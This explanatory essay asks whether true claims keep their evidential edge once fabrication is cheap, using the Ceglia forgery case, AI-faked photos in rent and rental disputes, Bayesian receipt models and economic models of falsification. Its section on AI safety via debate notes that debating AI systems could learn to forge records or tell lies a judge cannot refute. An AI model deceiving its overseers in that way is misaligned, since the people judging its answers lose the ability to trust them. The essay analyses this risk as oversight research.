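# Does the evidential advantage of true claims survive cheap fabrication of supporting material?

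## Why would true claims be easier to support than false ones?

True claims are usually thought to have an evidential advantage, meaning that they are easier to support with evidence than false ones, because events leave traces. A meeting leaves calendar entries, receipts and witnesses, while anyone who wants to prove a meeting that never happened has to make those traces up. Courts and fact-checkers rely on this difference, and since 2018 so have some researchers looking for ways to oversee AI systems more knowledgeable than their overseers. Making up traces used to take skill and money, but software that produces text, images and sound on request now supplies much of the skill at almost no cost. How much of the advantage remains is an open question.

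### One contract, two first pages

In June 2010, businessman Paul Ceglia sued Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook for a share of the company. He attached a two-page contract dated April 28, 2003. Parloff (2012) reported in *Facebook's revenge in court* that its terms gave Ceglia at least 50% of Facebook, and in some circumstances as much as 84%, in exchange for $1,000. Zuckerberg acknowledged that he had done programming work for Ceglia as a Harvard freshman. He said the real contract covered only StreetFax, a start-up of Ceglia's, and could not have mentioned Facebook because he did not think of Facebook until about December 2003.

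In a dispute like this, evidence is anything a party can put before the judge to make a claim more or less believable, and the judge is whoever has to decide without having seen the events. Fabrication means making evidence that purports to record something it does not. Authentication means establishing that evidence is what it purports to be, but authentic evidence does not necessarily prove the claim. For example, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Online Businessman For Multi-Billion Dollar Scheme* (2012), Ceglia had replaced page one of a real contract and kept page two, which carried the signatures. An expert could have authenticated both signatures and the claim would still have been false.

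When prosecutors announced their case, they alleged several mismatches. The margins, columns and spacing of page one differed from those of page two. Ceglia had also described emails in which Zuckerberg discussed Facebook with him, but investigators found none of them in Zuckerberg's Harvard account or on the university's backup tapes from November 2003 and October 2010. One of Ceglia's CDs held what looked like practice forgeries, and the genuine contract turned up in his own files. According to a court filing in *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg et al*, someone saved scans of its two pages to Ceglia's computer on the morning of March 3, 2004 and emailed them within about four minutes to a lawyer at Sidley Austin. Facebook's lawyer told a court that the firm's server still held a copy, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NY man suing Facebook must explain missing items*.

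Ceglia lost his lawsuit against Facebook. A magistrate judge found "clear and convincing evidence" that his contract was a "recently created fabrication", according to TechCentral.ie's *Judge recommends dismissal of lawsuit against Facebook*. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. The true account therefore won after nearly five years, but it is less obvious which of its advantages decided the case.

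### Four forms of the advantage

People may have any of four reasons for expecting true claims to have better evidence, and one reason can fail without the others failing.

The most common advantage is an *advantage in number*, which means that more genuine evidence exists for the true claim than for the false one. Zuckerberg had plenty, including real emails from 2004 in which he asked Ceglia for money he was owed. But the signature page and the two men's history of doing business were also genuine, and they fitted Ceglia's story. If Harvard had kept no backups and Zuckerberg had deleted his mail, the copy on Sidley Austin's server might have been the only document on his side, and Ceglia could have had more genuine evidence than he did. That would hardly have mattered, because one search would have found the copy, it agreed with everything else anyone knew, and a judge could have compared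 it with the forged page.

An *advantage in cost* exists when supporting a true claim costs less because its evidence only has to be found, not made. How much it costs to find the evidence depends on who controls access to it. Parloff found that a law firm considering whether to represent Ceglia had specialists examine his drives on March 29, 2011, and that they reported the genuine contract the next day. Facebook had no such access. It had to wait for discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant material. According to ABA Journal's *Redaction Flub Reveals Facebook Claim It Unearthed ‘Authentic Contract’ in Ceglia Suit*, it then complained that Ceglia was improperly withholding documents as confidential communications with his lawyers. Its forensic examiners had to go through three computers, three hard drives, 174 floppy disks and 1,087 CDs, while the forgery required retyping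 one page. On any plausible accounting, the true claim cost more to support here, even though it had more genuine evidence, that evidence was consistent, and the forgery contained flaws that an opponent could point to.

True claims have an *advantage in coherence* because genuine evidence fits the rest of the record without effort, while a forger has to make a forgery fit. Ceglia did this badly. He invented emails that should have been on someone else's server, and he had to explain why a half-owner of Facebook did nothing about it for seven years, which the appeals court said "belies common sense" (NDTV, 2015). A more careful forger would have left the StreetFax contract alone and produced a separate side letter of the same date, dealing only with Facebook, and no emails. Such a letter would have contradicted very little. Zuckerberg would still have had more genuine evidence, and his own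 mailbox would still have been easy to search. An examiner might also have caught the letter by its ink, but that is a physical flaw, unrelated to how well the letter's contents fit the record.

The remaining advantage is the *advantage in refutation*. A false case contains a flaw that an informed opponent can show to the judge, but this helps only if the judge can recognize the flaw. Ceglia had his own experts. His lawyers told the court that the two sides' forensic specialists disagreed in good faith about whether the contract was authentic, and that only a jury could settle the question. When prosecutors cited the genuine contract, Ceglia suggested that Zuckerberg might have hacked into his computers and planted it. At that point, a judge who could not tell good forensic work from bad would have been unable to decide, even after being shown the flaw. The copy of the genuine contract at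 an outside law firm made the planting story much harder to believe.

A 2025 rental dispute shows that refutation can fail, at least for a time. Vice's *Airbnb Host Accused of Using AI to Fake $16K in Damage*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian, describes a guest who pointed out that a coffee table had different damage in different photographs and offered an eyewitness to the state of the flat. Airbnb told her to pay about $7,000 anyway, then reversed its decision five days after journalists began asking questions. She alleges that the host manipulated the pictures, and the host did not respond. If she was right, Airbnb initially accepted a false claim even though an informed opponent had pointed out that the evidence for it was inconsistent.

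The main change since Ceglia's lawsuit is that fabrication takes less effort. Prosecutors accused him of doing practice runs, deleting files and creating backdated replacements. *原告在庭审中出示证据，右下角却显示AI生成？* (2026), from the Sichuan news outlet 川观新闻, relays a local court's account of a rent case in Dawu, in the Chinese province of Hubei. A landlord sought unpaid rent and utility bills but had no valid proof of the utility debt. The landlord's daughter, who was acting in the case, promised photographs of the meters and sent in pictures made with Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant. The judge noticed the Doubao watermark. Under questioning, the daughter also changed her account of the meters, first saying that they served only this flat and then that two households shared them, and she confessed. Her inconsistent story illustrates the advantage true claims have in coherence. The watermark does not, because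 it was there only because a software company had added it, and other tools leave none.

### Milton's confidence and Mill's doubt

The belief that truth wins a fair contest is centuries old. Milton gave its best-known statement in *Areopagitica*, his 1644 pamphlet against Parliament's licensing of books: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He argued that refuting falsehood suppresses it better than any censor could. In the terms used above, this is mostly a claim about refutation.

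Milton qualified this claim more than the quotation suggests. He conceded that truth can at first look less plausible than many errors to people influenced by prejudice and custom. He also did not object to an earlier order of Parliament that required the printer's name, and if possible the author's, to be registered. In the open encounter he described, readers could therefore learn where a book came from. He seems to have thought this small amount of authentication compatible with a free press.

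John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), defended free discussion as firmly as Milton but called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. He observed that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment will usually stop the spread of either. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. Mill's doubt does not transfer directly to forged evidence, because he was writing about persecution, but his account of truth's real advantage is more useful here. He thought that people can suppress a true opinion many times, but others will keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a moment favourable enough for it to survive. This is a version of the advantage in number, since evidence for a true claim keeps appearing. But it works over generations, and a court, an editor or a moderator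 at a rental company has to decide within weeks or months on the evidence available.

### How a fact-checker gets from claim to verdict

Fact-checkers begin by choosing a claim that evidence could settle, which excludes opinions and most predictions. They trace it to whoever first made it and establish exactly what it asserts. Then they look for evidence, preferably from sources close to the event, such as official statistics, court papers, original footage and people with direct knowledge. They weigh the claim against the evidence, give a verdict such as "true", "misleading" or "unproven", and publish their sources so that readers can retrace the work. Automated systems use fewer steps. The step that matters most for forgery is retrieval, in which the system selects a few passages from a large collection as evidence. A model then classifies those passages as supporting the claim, contradicting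 it or leaving it open.

The search for evidence relies on records being honest. Going to the primary document, as professionals usually do, does not help when that document is the one that was forged. A fact-checker who looked into Ceglia's false claim to half of Facebook in the summer of 2010 would have found a signed and dated contract in a court file, and against it a denial from the man with the most to lose. The genuine contract was on a private hard drive and a law firm's server. The right verdict would have been "unproven", which is a fairly good result for a false claim. Checkers do test authenticity, by looking for earlier copies of a photograph or telephoning the office that supposedly issued a letter, but each test takes time and they cannot run all of them on every document. An automated system that compares only the wording of passages with the wording of a claim does not test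 authenticity at all.

Fact-checkers rely mainly on the expectation that enough sound evidence is available and that fabricated evidence will conflict with it. They usually work without an opponent whose job is to attack the evidence they find. Debate between AI systems, by contrast, is designed to rely almost entirely on such an opponent.

### Debate between AI systems

The proposal comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, written at the AI company OpenAI. It addresses a problem of supervision. Developers train AI systems partly by having people approve or reject their answers, and this stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues suggested having a second system attack the answer. In the simplest version,

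1. both systems see a question;
2. each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same;
3. they take turns making short statements, up to a limit;
4. a human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing;
5. the reward is zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses, so each system learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

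In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement raises a point the judge had not considered, and the debate follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant to the two places.

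Irving and colleagues explain the power of such a procedure with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let H be a judge who can carry out only quick checks. Alone, the judge can answer a question q only if H(q) is a quick check. With one adviser, the judge can also answer questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?", where x is a proof the judge could not have found but can verify. With an opponent as well, the judge can answer "is there an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) accepts?" Alice then wins only if her statement survives every reply Bob could make. With many alternating turns and perfect play, a quick judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

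Counting primes shows the mechanism. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of those are below half of it. The difference is her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. She splits that half again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge can then settle a dispute too large for anyone to check by hand by testing whether that one number is prime.

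Human judges are not algorithms, and Irving and colleagues present the mathematics only as an analogy. For real debates, their proposal rests on what they call its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They write that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and experimenters have since tested it with human judges. If it does hold, honesty is the winning strategy and training should push both systems towards it. The claim is about refuting lies, and it is demanding because the refutation has to fit into a few statements that a layperson can follow. It runs against the common experience, known as Brandolini's law, that nonsense takes far more effort to refute than to produce. It also requires well-matched opponents. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

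Researchers test whether the opponent contributes anything by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one informed party argues for a single answer, which may be wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it. A judge who heard only Ceglia and his experts would be in a consultancy.

### The coin that nobody shows

Some questions involve more material than a judge can examine, such as an enormous image or the whole internet. For these, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of the material as they argue, but they say debate works only if "this revealed context cannot be a lie". They give the example of two debaters arguing over whether a coin came up heads or tails. If nobody ever reveals the coin, neither debater can refute the other, and the judge may as well guess.

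The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used evidence that could not be faked. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge, a small neural network, did not see. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them. Given six pixels picked at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the six, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. The true claim therefore had a real advantage over a false one supported by selective evidence, when all the evidence was guaranteed to be authentic.

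*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), a mathematical treatment of the proposal, makes the same assumption. In its model, the world is a list of features, debaters argue by stating the values of features, and the judge can check one feature per debate. The paper leaves out lies about features because an opponent can point out such a lie and the judge can then check and penalise it, so a debater never gains by telling one. This reasoning is sound when the judge can check the world directly, but it may fail when checking means opening another document, because the liar may have written that document too.

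Easy fabrication therefore affects the foundation of debate. Debate works by narrowing a large dispute to a point that the judge can settle. In the prime-counting case, that point is a calculation. In a dispute about what happened, it is a record, such as the first page of a contract or a photograph of a meter. If both sides can produce a convincing record, the judge can't tell which side is right, as with the unseen coin. Zero-sum reward makes this worse, because a system that wins by forging records will learn to forge them.

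However, a debate may need very little evidence that nobody can fake, provided that it bears on the claim that ends up deciding the debate. Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. They do not consider that limit serious, because Alice can state a pixel's colour without revealing it, and if she is lying, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. In their informal trials, players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie. In Ceglia's case, Sidley Austin's copy of the contract could serve as evidence of this kind because neither Ceglia nor Zuckerberg had held it.

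## How much does a document prove when forging one is cheap?

Most documents, unlike the copy of the contract on Sidley Austin's server, come from someone who wants to win. A judge who cannot spot a forgery has to ask how often such a document would turn up even if the claim were false. The judge can weigh the document using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, the judge multiplies the odds held beforehand by this ratio. If the claim seemed as likely to be true as false, a document with a ratio of 30 should raise the odds to 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 makes the claim less likely.

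### What a receipt is worth

Suppose a tenant says she paid a deposit in cash, the landlord denies it, and she produces a signed receipt. Let r be the probability that a genuine receipt exists if she paid, which is less than 1 because landlords forget to write receipts and tenants lose them. Let e be the probability that a genuine receipt exists if she did not pay, perhaps because the landlord signed it in advance. With the invented but plausible values r = 0.6 and e = 0.02, and no forgery, a receipt is 0.6/0.02 = 30 times as likely if she paid as if she did not.

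Now let any tenant without a genuine receipt forge one with probability f, well enough that the judge cannot tell. A tenant who paid will turn up with a receipt if she has a genuine one, which has probability r, or if she has none and forges it, which has probability (1 − r)f. A tenant who did not pay has the same two routes, with e in place of r. So:

likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)f) / (e + (1 − e)f)

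The formula counts honest tenants as possible forgers because someone who paid but lost the receipt has a motive to forge one and would feel little guilt about it. If only tenants who did not pay are willing to forge, the numerator shrinks to r and the ratio becomes r / (e + (1 − e)f). The table gives both versions of the ratio, along with the probability a judge should reach after starting from even odds.

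| Chance that a tenant without a receipt forges one (f) | Ratio if anyone may forge | Probability | Ratio if only non-payers forge | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 97% | 30 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 84% | 5.1 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 61% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.6 | 38% |

The ratio falls fastest while forgery is still rare. When just 2% of tenants without a receipt forge one, it has already halved to about 15, because forged receipts are then about as common among non-payers as genuine but misleading ones. The ratio can never exceed 1/f, since the numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least f. If one claimant in ten would forge a missing document, no document can have a ratio above 10. Forgery therefore lowers the ratio most for the documents people trust most. A weak kind of evidence, with r = 0.6 and e = 0.3, starts with a ratio of 2 and still has 1.7 when f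 reaches 0.1.

The starting odds matter too. A judge who gave the tenant one chance in ten would raise that to 77% after seeing an unforgeable receipt, but only to 15% at f = 0.5. Cheap forgery especially hurts true claims that are surprising, because they need strong evidence and a document that is cheap to forge no longer provides it.

Software that forges receipts can also find genuine ones by searching old mail and bank records. This raises r in the formula but helps very little, because the forgeries in the denominator limit the ratio. At f = 0.5, even if every paying tenant found a genuine receipt, the ratio would rise only from 1.6 to 2.0.

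The right-hand columns show that a judge does worse when honest people refuse to forge. At f = 1, every non-payer has a receipt while 40% of payers have none, so holding a receipt is a sign of not having paid. A liar who understood this would sometimes not show a receipt. If forging is free, liars do best to forge about 59% of the time, which is (r − e)/(1 − e). At that rate, receipts are equally common among payers and non-payers, so a judge learns nothing from whether someone has one.

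Checking for forgeries restores much of a document's value as evidence. If an examiner catches 90% of forgeries and never flags a genuine document, a receipt that passes at f = 0.5 is as strong evidence as an unchecked one at f = 0.05. Its ratio is about 9, which raises a claim from even odds to a 90% probability. Even if everybody without a receipt forged one, a receipt that passed would have a ratio of 5.4. But authentication technology would have to maintain these rates against forgers who adapt, and cheap fabrication lets them adapt by making new versions. If a forger can run the same test and each new version has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten versions will pass 65% of the time. The ratio at f = 0.5 then drops from 9 to about 2.2.

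### Ten documents from one hand

People often respond to doubts about one document by producing more. This works if the documents are independent, meaning that a judge who already knows whether the claim is true would learn nothing about the other documents from finding out how one came about. The ratios of independent documents multiply, so ten of them at f = 0.5, each with a ratio of 1.57, have a joint ratio of about 90, which takes a judge from even odds to 99%. The advantage in number can therefore survive a lot of forgery if the forgers act separately.

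Supporting documents usually aren't independent. A tenant who forges a receipt can also forge a bank slip, a text message and a note from a friend, and if forgery is easy, she has no reason to stop there. If all ten documents are genuine together or forged together, they count as one document, and the right answer is still 61%. A judge who treats them as independent and multiplies their likelihood ratios will believe the claim with 99% confidence.

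A full set of ten documents can be weaker evidence than a single document. Suppose that each of ten genuine records survives independently with the same r and e as before, and that half of all claimants would forge whatever is missing. Complete sets of genuine records are rare even when the claim is true, since 0.6 to the tenth power is about 0.6%. Nearly every complete set therefore comes from a forger, and its ratio is barely above 1. A file with six of the ten records is much stronger evidence because a forger would have filled the gaps, though a forger who knows this will leave some.

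Judges learn more by counting independent sources than by counting documents, but a search system that picks passages by their wording does not count sources for them. One record that the tenant could not have forged or altered, with a ratio of 30, outweighs seven independent records of the kind that half of all claimants would forge.

### Fallis on what a video tells its viewer

The philosopher Don Fallis makes a similar argument about video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He uses philosopher Brian Skyrms's idea that a signal carries information about a state of the world when the signal is more likely when that state holds than when it doesn't. Deepfakes are realistic videos, made with machine learning, of people saying and doing things they did not say or do. They make it more likely that a video of an event exists even though the event never happened. Fallis concludes that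 videos, including genuine ones, now carry less information.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, define the measure behind this. The amount of information a video R carries about what it shows, S, is the likelihood ratio P(R|S)/P(R|not-S). They compare this to the bright stripes of venomous coral snakes, which some harmless milk snakes nearly match. As milk snakes multiply, the stripes become weaker evidence of venom for a predator, even if coral snakes don't change. In their video example, footage of a politician committing a crime is 90% likely to be true before deepfakes and 50% likely afterwards. For a viewer who started from even odds, the ratio falls from 9 to 1. With the receipt numbers, the same fall would require undetected forgery to rise from about one claimant in twenty to all of them.

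Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce information but deny that the loss is serious. They argue that animal signals stay fairly reliable despite mimics when cheating takes more resources than honesty, when others punish cheats, or when sender and receiver want the same thing, and they find similar safeguards in photography. They add that it can be worthwhile to keep trusting videos even if most are fake, as long as mistakes do little harm. For example, if most fakes show cats in funny situations, people who believe them lose little. They also point out that fakes depend on trust in genuine images and would destroy that trust if they became too common.

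Their argument that convincing fakes are hard to make is out of date. In 2022 they could write that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, and a good deal of source footage. They conceded that images might lose their value as evidence if fake ones became as easy to make as genuine ones. This has happened for still pictures of ordinary things, as the faked meter photographs in the Dawu rent case show. The argument about mimics is weak for a different reason. A litigant with a single case gets the whole benefit of a forgery and bears almost none of the harm it does to trust in receipts, so that harm doesn't deter the litigant.

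Mistakes in court also have serious consequences. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) apply Fallis's account to fakes that cost nothing and that no test can tell from genuine recordings. They expect such fakes to be more concentrated in courtrooms than elsewhere, because the parties have strong motives to introduce them. So f in the formula depends on the dispute as well as the technology. With the same tools, f might be near zero for holiday videos and above a half for contested contracts.

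Other philosophers have proposed ways to keep f low without detecting fakes. Keith Raymond Harris observes that a video's value depends on its source, so viewers can still trust footage from an outlet they have reason to trust. Joshua Habgood-Coote expects professional norms to restrain video makers as they restrained photographers. Diamantis and colleagues reply that a news channel has the same problem with footage from its informants, that courts have no trusted channels, and that most plaintiffs and defendants do not belong to a profession with norms about video. These objections seem right for courts, but Harris's point still holds for a fact-checker who can ask a known photographer for the original file.

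Diamantis and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic. People have always been able to lie without any materials, and courts have dealt with this by having each side question the other's witnesses and by looking at context. They propose treating recordings more like testimony, so that a recording is only as good as the people and circumstances behind it. Regina Rini had already argued that people speak truthfully partly because a recording might expose them, so witnesses too become less reliable once recordings carry less weight as evidence. Diamantis and colleagues answer that courts relied on testimony before cameras existed, but this does not show that those courts decided cases as accurately as courts with recordings do.

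### A judge who subtracts the exaggeration

So far f has been fixed, but forgers respond to what forging costs and what it brings in, and judges know this. In one economic model, a judge who understands the forger's incentives can recover the truth completely.

Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, published online in 2007, consider a dispute over an amount x, such as the damages a defendant owes. Both parties know x and the judge does not. Party A wants a high award and party B a low one. Party i presents a case for some amount xᵢ, meaning a story with documents and witnesses that make it plausible, and pays

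c + 0.5(xᵢ − x)²

where c is a fixed cost of appearing and the rest is the falsification cost, which is what the party pays to present evidence that departs from the truth. Because the distance is squared, the first small exaggeration is almost free, and twice the exaggeration costs four times as much.

If the judge hears only A, the outcome works out as follows.

1. The judge expects A to exaggerate by a certain amount and subtracts it. Each further dollar that A claims still raises the award by a dollar.
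2. When A is already exaggerating by d, the next dollar of exaggeration costs d, because the slope of 0.5d² is d.
3. A therefore keeps going until d = 1, where the next dollar would cost more than it brings in.
4. The judge can work this out, subtracts 1 and awards exactly x.

A gains nothing from exaggerating, but if A presented the truth, the judge would still subtract 1 and the award would be too low. Emons and Fluet find it somewhat surprising that A falsifies as much before this shrewd judge as before one who believes every word.

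When the judge hears both sides, A overstates by 0.5 and B understates by 0.5, and the judge again arrives at x by averaging the two submissions. Each side distorts less because its submission now has only half the influence on the award. Total falsification costs fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But both parties now pay the fixed cost of appearing, c, so hearing both saves money overall only if c is below 0.25. This is a small theoretical argument for debate over consultancy, and it does not require either party to expose the other's lies.

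Emons and Fluet also look at hearings in which B can respond after seeing A's submission. One possible outcome is that neither party falsifies anything, because A knows that B would respond to any exaggeration by distorting in the other direction. But it is still possible that both distort by 0.5, and Emons and Fluet admit that it is unclear why the parties would settle on the honest outcome.

If the 0.5 is replaced with a number k, falsification costs k(xᵢ − x)², and a smaller k means cheaper fabrication. The next dollar of exaggeration costs 2kd, and a lone party stops where this equals 1, at d = 1/(2k). Two opposed parties each stop at half that distance. Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the lone party's exaggeration from 1 to 10, and lowering it to 0.005 raises it to 100. Spending on falsification also rises, from 0.5 to 5 and then to 50, because the party falsifies so much more.

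Even so, the judge learns the truth, because everyone exaggerates by the same known amount. The judge only has to subtract 100 instead of 1. This holds for any k above zero, so in the model cheap fabrication wastes money but misleads nobody unless it is completely free. That result depends on two assumptions that Emons and Fluet state and that rarely hold in practice.

They assume that x can be any number, so there is always room to exaggerate further, but real claims have ceilings. Suppose the dispute is about what percentage of a company the plaintiff owns. At k = 0.05, plaintiffs who own more than 90% would need to claim more than 100% to stand out. They cannot, so they all present a contract for 100%, and some who own slightly less than 90% do the same to pass for full owners. At k = 0.005, every plaintiff, even one who owns nothing, may find it worthwhile to present a contract for the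 whole company. A judge who sees only such contracts, and who thinks all shares equally likely beforehand, can do no better than award 50% each time. The tenant's receipt is an extreme case, because she either has one or does not, and a truthful tenant cannot present more than a liar can.

Emons and Fluet also assume that the judge knows how good each party is at falsifying. Suppose that half of all plaintiffs are clumsy forgers with k = 0.5, half are skilled ones with k = 0.05, and the judge cannot tell which kind a plaintiff is. A claim of 50 might come from a clumsy plaintiff owed 49 or a skilled one owed 40. If the judge splits the difference and awards 44.5, the skilled plaintiff gets 4.5 too much and the clumsy one 4.5 too little. A plaintiff who refuses to falsify does worst. New forging tools are likely to widen these differences in skill while they spread, because some people will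 learn to use them well sooner than others, and judges will not know who. Emons and Fluet conjecture that such uncertainty makes it more useful to hear both sides, but they do not prove it.

### Evidence that costs a liar more

In that model, evidence works because departing from the truth costs money. *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* (Sanchirico 2001) states the principle more generally, treating evidence as a costly signal. The idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who used it to explain how employers could infer a worker's ability from a degree. In Sanchirico's account, legal evidence is special because the cost of producing it depends on what the party did earlier.

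He imagines a regulator who wants firms to follow a rule that costs them $100,000. Presenting certain evidence costs $20,000 for a firm that complied and $140,000 for a firm that did not. The regulator fines any firm $130,000 unless it presents that evidence. A firm that complied spends $20,000 to avoid the fine, while a firm that did not comply finds it cheaper to pay the fine. Compliance saves a firm $110,000 at the hearing, more than the $100,000 it costs, so the firm complies.

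If the evidence costs every firm the same amount, compliance makes no difference at the hearing, because all of them present it at $50 and none of them do at $1,000,000. The advantage of complying depends only on how much more the evidence costs a dishonest firm than a compliant one. A forged study, contract or photograph therefore does not have to be free to ruin a system of evidence. If software cut the dishonest firm's cost from $140,000 to $25,000, every firm would present the evidence, complying would save just $5,000 at the hearing, and no firm would pay $100,000 to comply for that saving.

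Under Sanchirico's principle, evidence can be useful even when its likelihood ratio is 1. If the regulator raises the fine to $150,000, both kinds of firm present the evidence, and the regulator can no longer tell them apart from the evidence alone. Firms still comply, because presenting the evidence dishonestly costs $120,000 more than presenting it honestly. A court can therefore deter wrongdoing without learning the truth, as long as lying to it is expensive. This doesn't help fact-checkers or debate judges, who need to know what happened.

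Punishing forgers adds a legal penalty to the cost of falsification, but Sanchirico replies that someone then has to prove the perjury, which again takes evidence. Prosecutors also seldom bring such charges in civil cases, he notes. He argues that witnesses are useful because chance and the laws of physics select the true ones, whose stories agree even when a lawyer asks something unexpected, whereas false witnesses need coaching and may want payment for the risk. These obstacles remain when documents become cheap to forge, because a forged receipt does not help its owner through a cross-examination.

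Sanchirico and Triantis (2004), in *Evidence Arbitrage*, show that a small gap between the cost of forging evidence and the cost of presenting true evidence can be enough to deter forgery. In their example, a buyer sues a seller for breach of contract and has zero, one, two or three levels of evidence (none, low, medium or high). Presenting true evidence costs $1 per level and forging costs $2 per level. If the court awards slightly less than $2 per level, the buyer presents exactly what she has. With medium evidence, she spends $2 and collects almost $4. Forging another level would cost $2 and bring in slightly less, while holding back a level would save $1 and lose almost $2. The court can therefore infer what evidence she really has from what she presents.

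The award per level must be more than true evidence costs and less than forgery costs, which here means between $1 and $2. The width of this range is the cost advantage of true evidence. If the cost of forging falls to $1.10 per level, the range narrows to ten cents. If it falls to $1 or less, no award works, because any award large enough to bring out true evidence also makes forgery profitable.

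Courts also rarely adjust awards to each level of evidence. They set thresholds, such as the burden of proof, which invite forgery even when it is relatively expensive. If moving from low to medium evidence raises the buyer's award by $3, she will spend $2 to forge the difference. Sanchirico and Triantis also give the example of a buyer who receives a fixed payment for showing at least 50 broken widgets and nothing for fewer. A buyer with 45 has a strong reason to fabricate five more. They argue that the parties to a contract might accept such forgery in advance if the threat of it makes the seller more careful at a lower overall cost. But the threshold hinders anyone trying to find out how many widgets broke, and verdicts such as "true" and "unproven" depend on the same sort of threshold.

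### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured what happens to one kind of written signal when it becomes much easier to produce. They studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for one-off tasks and attach a short proposal. They had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one engaged with the job post. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $25.67, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250.

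Employers had good reason to care whether a proposal was specific. Workers spent about a minute and a half on the average application. Those who spent longer wrote more specific proposals and, when hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The text had little value in itself, but it showed that the worker had read the job post, which able workers were more willing to do.

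In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. In the sample from after March 26, 2024, the average score was 7.50, up from 5.16, and proposals written with the tool averaged 11.88. Among the proposals written with the tool, those with higher scores had taken less time. The value of a one-standard-deviation improvement fell to $14.85, and the weight employers gave to each point of the score dropped by almost two thirds. High scores no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully. Scores varied more than before, so Galdin and Silbert rule out the explanation that all proposals had come to look alike. Time spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers could no longer tell from the text how much time a worker had spent.

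Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed the written signal. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less often once employers relied more on price. Employers also had little else to judge ability by, since reputation and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability.

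A worker who uses AI to write a tailored proposal may be telling the truth throughout, so the study is evidence about Sanchirico's gap in cost and does not directly measure the effect of forged documents. The simulation also goes further than the observed market, where employers still attached some value to a good proposal, possibly because they had not fully adjusted or because some workers still wrote their own. Within those limits, the study shows that a signal can lose much of its value within about two years, even when the honest version took less than two minutes to produce.

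Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform and found that access to the writing tool made cover letters more tailored and brought workers more callbacks. Weak writers' letters improved most. Each applicant therefore has a reason to use the tool, whatever it does to the usefulness of cover letters in general. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models improved weaker applicants' letters most and made letters less informative, but in its data the improvement did not lead to more interviews. The improvement was concentrated in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

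The economist Bo Cowgill gives a reason not to generalise too quickly. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast about his paper of the same name, he explains that AI writing tools flatten the differences between applicants under some conditions and sharpen them under others. If the most able people also get the most out of the tools, their applications may stand out more than before. Similarly, people with a true claim might gain more from AI than people with a false one, for example by using it to find records that an outsider can confirm, which a liar cannot do. Judging by the receipt calculation, finding more documents that could be forged would not be enough.

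### When the judge mistakes good evidence for bad

Even if forging is free, the side telling the truth may keep an advantage if it has a better kind of evidence and the judge can sometimes recognize it. Yee (2008), in *Dueling experts and imperfect verification*, models a case with two partisan experts. Each expert presents good evidence, which has some bearing on the truth, when it supports his side, and otherwise manufactures bad evidence, which has none. The two experts therefore always contradict each other, as the specialists did over Ceglia's contract. The judge tries to tell which evidence is good but sometimes mistakes good evidence for bad or bad for good.

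Yee's partly reassuring conclusion is that any good evidence always reaches the judge, because it helps one of the experts and the other side cannot keep it out by forging. In an earlier version, *Dueling Experts, Evidence Production, and Imperfect Verification*, he also reports, to his surprise, that the verdict depends on the quality of the evidence and not on the quality of the experts.

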